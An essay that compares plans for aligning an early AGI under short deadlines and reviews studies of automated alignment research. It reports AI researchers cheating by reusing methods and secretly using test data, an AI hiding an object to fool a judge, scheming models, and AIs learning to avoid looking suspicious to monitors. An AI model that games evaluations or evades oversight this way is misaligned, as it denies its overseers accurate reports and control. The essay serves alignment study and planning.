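| | Amplified reasoning | Emergency learning | Pivotal act by a limited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | Months with a trusted starting model and people trained to split questions; years without them | Weeks, with a language model as judge | Years |
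| Capability needed | An AI that imitates careful reasoning well | An AI that can do the job, and another that can judge it | An AI well beyond people at the necessary technology |
| What the team must trust | The first model, and people's ability to find flaws in long arguments | The labels, the judges, and the AI's grasp of what the bad examples have in common | The limits on a dangerous system, and whoever gives it orders |
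| Earliest visible sign of failure | Wrong answers to questions with known answers, within days | New judges' scores fall while the reward model's rise, within weeks | A weaker version breaks its limits in a test, or else the act itself goes wrong |
| Does it stop other developers? | Only if the safe product displaces theirs | No | Yes, if the act works |

The preparation times are rough guesses. The last two rows make the choice difficult, because the only plan that directly stops other developers is also the one whose failure is most likely to be noticed too late.

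### One day

In 2022, somebody posted a short story to an online forum and asked readers what they would do. A researcher working late discovers that her new model is a human-level AGI. She has a copy on her laptop, and a company server holds the records of how she built it. The chief executive doesn't take the risk of extinction seriously, will see the records the next afternoon, and will run a larger version within 24 hours. She phones for advice at 1:27 in the morning.

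One reply ruled out debate and ordinary training on human ratings, because both take more than a day to set up. Its fallback was to train the model on written comments:

1. Ask the model for an answer that fits human values.
2. Tell it in words how to improve the answer.
3. Have it write several revisions, and pick the one that best follows the comments.
4. Train it on the whole exchange, and repeat.

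Training on written feedback is similar to emergency learning, but people give the model comments instead of scores. A good developer could have it running in under an hour. In an earlier experiment, 100 written comments made GPT-3 better at summarising than a version OpenAI had trained on human ratings. Twenty people who each commented on ten answers an hour could produce 1,600 comments in a working day, so the team would have plenty of feedback. But nobody had tried the method for alignment, and a day is too short to find out whether the model has learned good values or only how to sound as if it has.

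Most of the other replies were about preventing anyone from running the model. People suggested deleting it, destroying the hardware, or convincing the chief executive that it was just a bad chatbot. One reader wanted to bargain with the AGI by helping it into space ten minutes early if it agreed to spare the Earth. The stars in our supercluster of galaxies turn about 10²² kg of matter into light every second, which adds up to about the mass of the Earth in ten minutes. Another reader pointed out that the Earth is worth far more than the same mass in stars to an AI that starts here and needs materials for its first spacecraft. The first reader later agreed that the deal was unlikely to work.

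With one day left, not running the model is the only sensible choice. This only delays the problem, because the model in the story is a slight variation on a known design and somebody else would probably find it. Someone replied that preparing for a 24-hour emergency has almost no value, since a warning of months or years is much more likely and preparing for that would help in more situations. That seems right, although a company could, with little effort, decide in advance who is allowed to switch a model off and whom they should call.

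### Six months

Emergency learning becomes practical if the team has six months. The team could collect labels in days and set up a judge in weeks, leaving about five months for testing.

Amplification is possible on a smaller scale. People could split questions and have existing models answer the parts, as long as someone first tested the method on questions with known answers. Repeated distillation is harder to fit in. Seven rounds, each with two weeks of training and two weeks of testing, would take 28 weeks, two more than the team has. The team would probably have to skip some of the tests or stop after a few rounds.

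The team cannot carry out a pivotal act unless somebody has already done most of the work, but it could still use what it learned to persuade other developers and governments to slow down.

Other developers' AI would also keep improving during those months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. After another six months at that rate, 27 hours would become about 86, or roughly two working weeks. A safety test that was adequate at the start of that period could be too easy by the end.

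### Two years

Two years is long enough to prepare what a team with only six months would need to have already: a starting model meant for amplification, people who are good at splitting questions into simpler ones, and a large collection of labelled behaviour. It might also be long enough to develop equipment for inspecting data centres, which would make an agreement between countries easier to enforce.

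But at the same rate of doubling, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold in two years, to more than a year of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but a team that spent two years perfecting a method for today's models could easily finish with one unsuited to the AI that exists by then.

Competitors also matter more over two years. Yudkowsky guesses that if the leading company could already build a catastrophic AI at the start of that period, five others could do so by the end. In that case, a plan that protects only the team's own system isn't enough. The team would be wise to build the six-month version first, in case the deadline arrives early, and spend the remaining time on an agreement and better methods.

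### Using the proposals together

Amplification produces the careful judgements that emergency learning needs as labels. In the case of the AI that hides the strawberry behind the plate, one helper could describe what each camera shows, another could check whether the plate blocks the judge's view, and a third could look for signs of tampering. A person would combine their answers into a label. The reward model would learn from thousands of these labels, and the AI would train on the reward model's scores.

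The cost depends heavily on the size of the tree. At one cent a call, 2,000 labels would cost about $390,000 with the tree of 19,531 consultations, but $620 with a tree that has only two levels below the question and needs 31 calls. The team could use small trees for most episodes and save the large ones for cases where the small trees disagree.

The trained AI could then work inside a limited system, with an off switch, a bounded task and a separate checker. Suppose the training has an 80% chance of working and the limits have an independent 80% chance of holding. If either is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the team has a 96% chance of avoiding one. If the team needs both, the chance is 64%. The 96% figure is more realistic for modest jobs, but 64% is probably more realistic for a pivotal act, since the team has to loosen the limits to allow such a large effect.

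An AI that judges behaviour has to understand people, but a limited AI is safer if it doesn't. The team could therefore use separate systems for judging behaviour and designing machines, and keep information about people away from the one that designs machines.

### Plans for an early AGI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through a similar emergency in 2022. His imaginary company, Magma, expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It then has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. Magma could cause a catastrophe by using its AI, but if it holds back, someone less careful might cause one.

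Karnofsky's plan borrows from all three proposals. Magma rewards behaviour that a supervisor approves of, as in emergency learning. AI helpers look for mistakes that the supervisor missed, which is a form of amplification. Magma also trains its AI on simulated chances to seize power, much like Armstrong's extreme examples. The finished systems would strengthen computer security, do alignment research and help governments enforce agreements. Enforcement comes closest to a pivotal act, though he wanted Magma to work with a government.

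One of his suggestions was to penalise misbehaviour especially heavily when it is hard to catch. If the supervisor catches a trick only 5% of the time and an uncaught trick earns one point, the penalty must exceed 19 points for the trick to lose points on average. Two people who extended his scenario replied that the supervisor would also need to make very few false accusations. If 1% of runs involve the trick and the supervisor wrongly accuses 1% of honest runs, about 95% of these huge penalties will fall on honest runs, and the AI would mostly learn to avoid looking suspicious.

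They also suggested that Magma might do best to let a competitor go first. Suppose Magma starts with a 10% chance of producing an aligned system and its competitor with a 4% chance. If Magma's tests go badly, its chance could easily drop below 4%. Few companies would step aside at that point, so the companies would have to agree on it beforehand.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research found Karnofsky's list insufficient. His *What's the short timeline plan?* describes a hypothetical company that expects AGI by 2027 and won't accept more than a three-month delay. Hobbhahn thinks such a company must at least keep its model and methods from being stolen and ensure that the first AI to substantially speed up alignment research isn't successfully scheming (secretly working against its developers).

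Hobbhahn compares the plan to putting brakes on a car before anyone has thought about airbags. The first layer is mostly monitoring, security, and control, a family of methods that try to prevent harm even if the AI is scheming. These resemble the outer limits on a task-directed system, but they don't require the AI to have limited goals. To keep the model's written reasoning honest and readable, the plan would let running costs double for ordinary work and rise to as much as five times the normal level for high-stakes work. Research on overseeing stronger models, which includes amplification, is in the second layer because Hobbhahn thinks betting on a breakthrough is too risky.

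The plan includes nothing like a pivotal act, and it assumes that governments won't react in time. A commenter wanted a second plan that relied on governments, with demonstrations of dangerous abilities, briefings for senior officials, and instructions for the other laboratories if one laboratory got far ahead.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from 2025, is named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and examine it with several methods. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier version, change the training and try again. The training step uses human preferences and AI-assisted oversight, so it is based on reward learning and amplification. The cycle of catching problems and starting over doesn't come from any of the three proposals.

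The author admits that with repeated attempts, a misaligned model may eventually pass the tests. Suppose the tests catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the first model to pass is misaligned about 5% of the time. If only one attempt in twenty does, the first to pass is misaligned about 49% of the time. The team would need about two attempts on average in the first case and ten in the second, so a long run of failures should make it trust the model that finally passes much less. Anthropic also expects the method to become unreliable once AI is far better than people at reasoning.

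Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is the closest to Christiano's. AI helps people judge other AI, and those judgements guide the training. In case that fails, developers also restrict the AI's access and monitor its actions, as they would with an employee who might be a spy. The team chose methods that developers could add quickly to existing training, because it thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The plan relies on AI's abilities growing without large jumps, and leaves superintelligence for later. It doesn't address dangers from competition between developers, so it doesn't stop anyone else either.

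### Having AI do the research

In all these plans, AI may eventually do some of the safety research. This would be a looser version of amplification, in which AI systems carry out whole research projects and people check the results. It could also give a team some of the extra research time that Arbital proposed getting from fifty researchers copied into software.

AI is already speeding up research in general. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks isn't public either.

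AI is also getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems, including one type that involves making a model resist hostile prompts. The models and experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran them. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. With only eight problems, the true efficiency ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

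This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Getting the same result in half the time would help a team in a hurry, but alignment may need a better result than people can currently get. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, easily checked answers.

Designing experiments is only part of research. TasteVal gave everyone a fixed problem, so it doesn't show whether models can also decide which problems are worth solving.

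Models have done worse on tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment researchers spend much of their time on these two kinds of work. Training on reward has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

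Everyday research inside AI companies also seems harder for models than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By the OpenAI comparison, a model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours would handle real research tasks of about one hour.

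### Results on alignment itself

The best evidence about alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study covered ten problems that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel as researchers for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, and saw how each method scored. A separate program rejected any method that made the model noticeably less capable.

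The best-scoring methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Practising on only one test didn't produce improvements that carried over, so a team would need several tests for each problem.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans worked on, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the AI from a human idea didn't help. At about $4 an hour each, five AI researchers working for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

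Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was unequal. The people couldn't test their ideas and improve them, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by five points, the best would appear about 13 points better than average. The unseen tests make it unlikely that luck explains everything, but a fair comparison would let people try again too.

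A monitor caught the AI researchers cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others secretly used test data. These cases were excluded, but nobody knows how many the monitor missed.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for ways to have weak models supervise stronger ones. This task is closer to Christiano's central problem than reducing flattery is. If AI can make real progress on it, the team could use early AI researchers to improve the oversight of later ones.

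### Mistakes that look like progress

A team can use a computer to check whether a model flatters people less, but it can't safely check whether a superintelligence will turn on people by deploying it and waiting. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the lack of a safe check for such questions could ruin automated alignment research even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, is a co-author.

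Some proposals rely on AI researchers to produce evidence that the next model is safe, and that model then helps produce evidence about the one after it. At each step, somebody has to decide how much the available tests reveal about behaviour that can't be tested, and how to combine hundreds of results. People are bad at both, so their approval is not a reliable guide, and neither is an AI trained to win it.

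Combining the results is hard because they may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a team starts with even odds that a model is scheming, then gets ten reassuring results, each three times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the results are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 59,049 to 1. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one result, which would leave the odds near 3 to 1 and about a 25% chance that the model is scheming. A team that wrongly treated the results as independent could make a disastrous decision even if every individual study were accurate.

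Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and there may be far too many results for anyone to see how they depend on each other. Eventually, people may not be able to follow the arguments.

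An alignment team may not get another chance after it deploys a dangerous model. Other sciences have corrected their mistakes by trying again. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments helped prove them wrong.

One reply is to use AIs as researchers only on questions that tests can settle. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly for this reason. This is a good rule for an emergency and would still let AIs do a lot of useful work, such as looking for loopholes, repeating experiments and checking formal proofs. But people would have to choose the tests and decide what the results meant.

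Another reply is to train AI on research that people can judge and hope its good judgement carries over to research they can't. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the two leading options, but a team couldn't measure directly whether it had worked and would have to predict this instead. Their other option is to split difficult judgements into easier ones, as amplification and debate do. They warn that existing methods have no good way to combine evidence that shares the same hidden mistake. Automated alignment research therefore still needs a solution to Christiano's problem before people can trust its most important conclusions.

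*Putting up Bumpers* and DeepMind's plan both aim to take steps small enough that the checks used on one model still work on the next. Small steps would make each judgement easier, but the team would have to make more of them. A tired human team with six months left would also make plenty of mistakes without AI. The relevant comparison is therefore between rushed decisions made with AI's help and those made without it, and nobody has measured which are worse.

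How much time AI could save depends on how much of the judgement people keep. Suppose AI does 60% of the research ten times faster, while people do the remaining 40% at their usual speed. The whole project goes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2 times as fast, so about thirteen months of work gets done in six. The hope in *What’s the short timeline plan?* is to fit 100 years of human safety research into less than one. At that speed, less than 1% of the work could still go at a human pace, so AI would have to make nearly all of the judgements that people don't yet know how to check.
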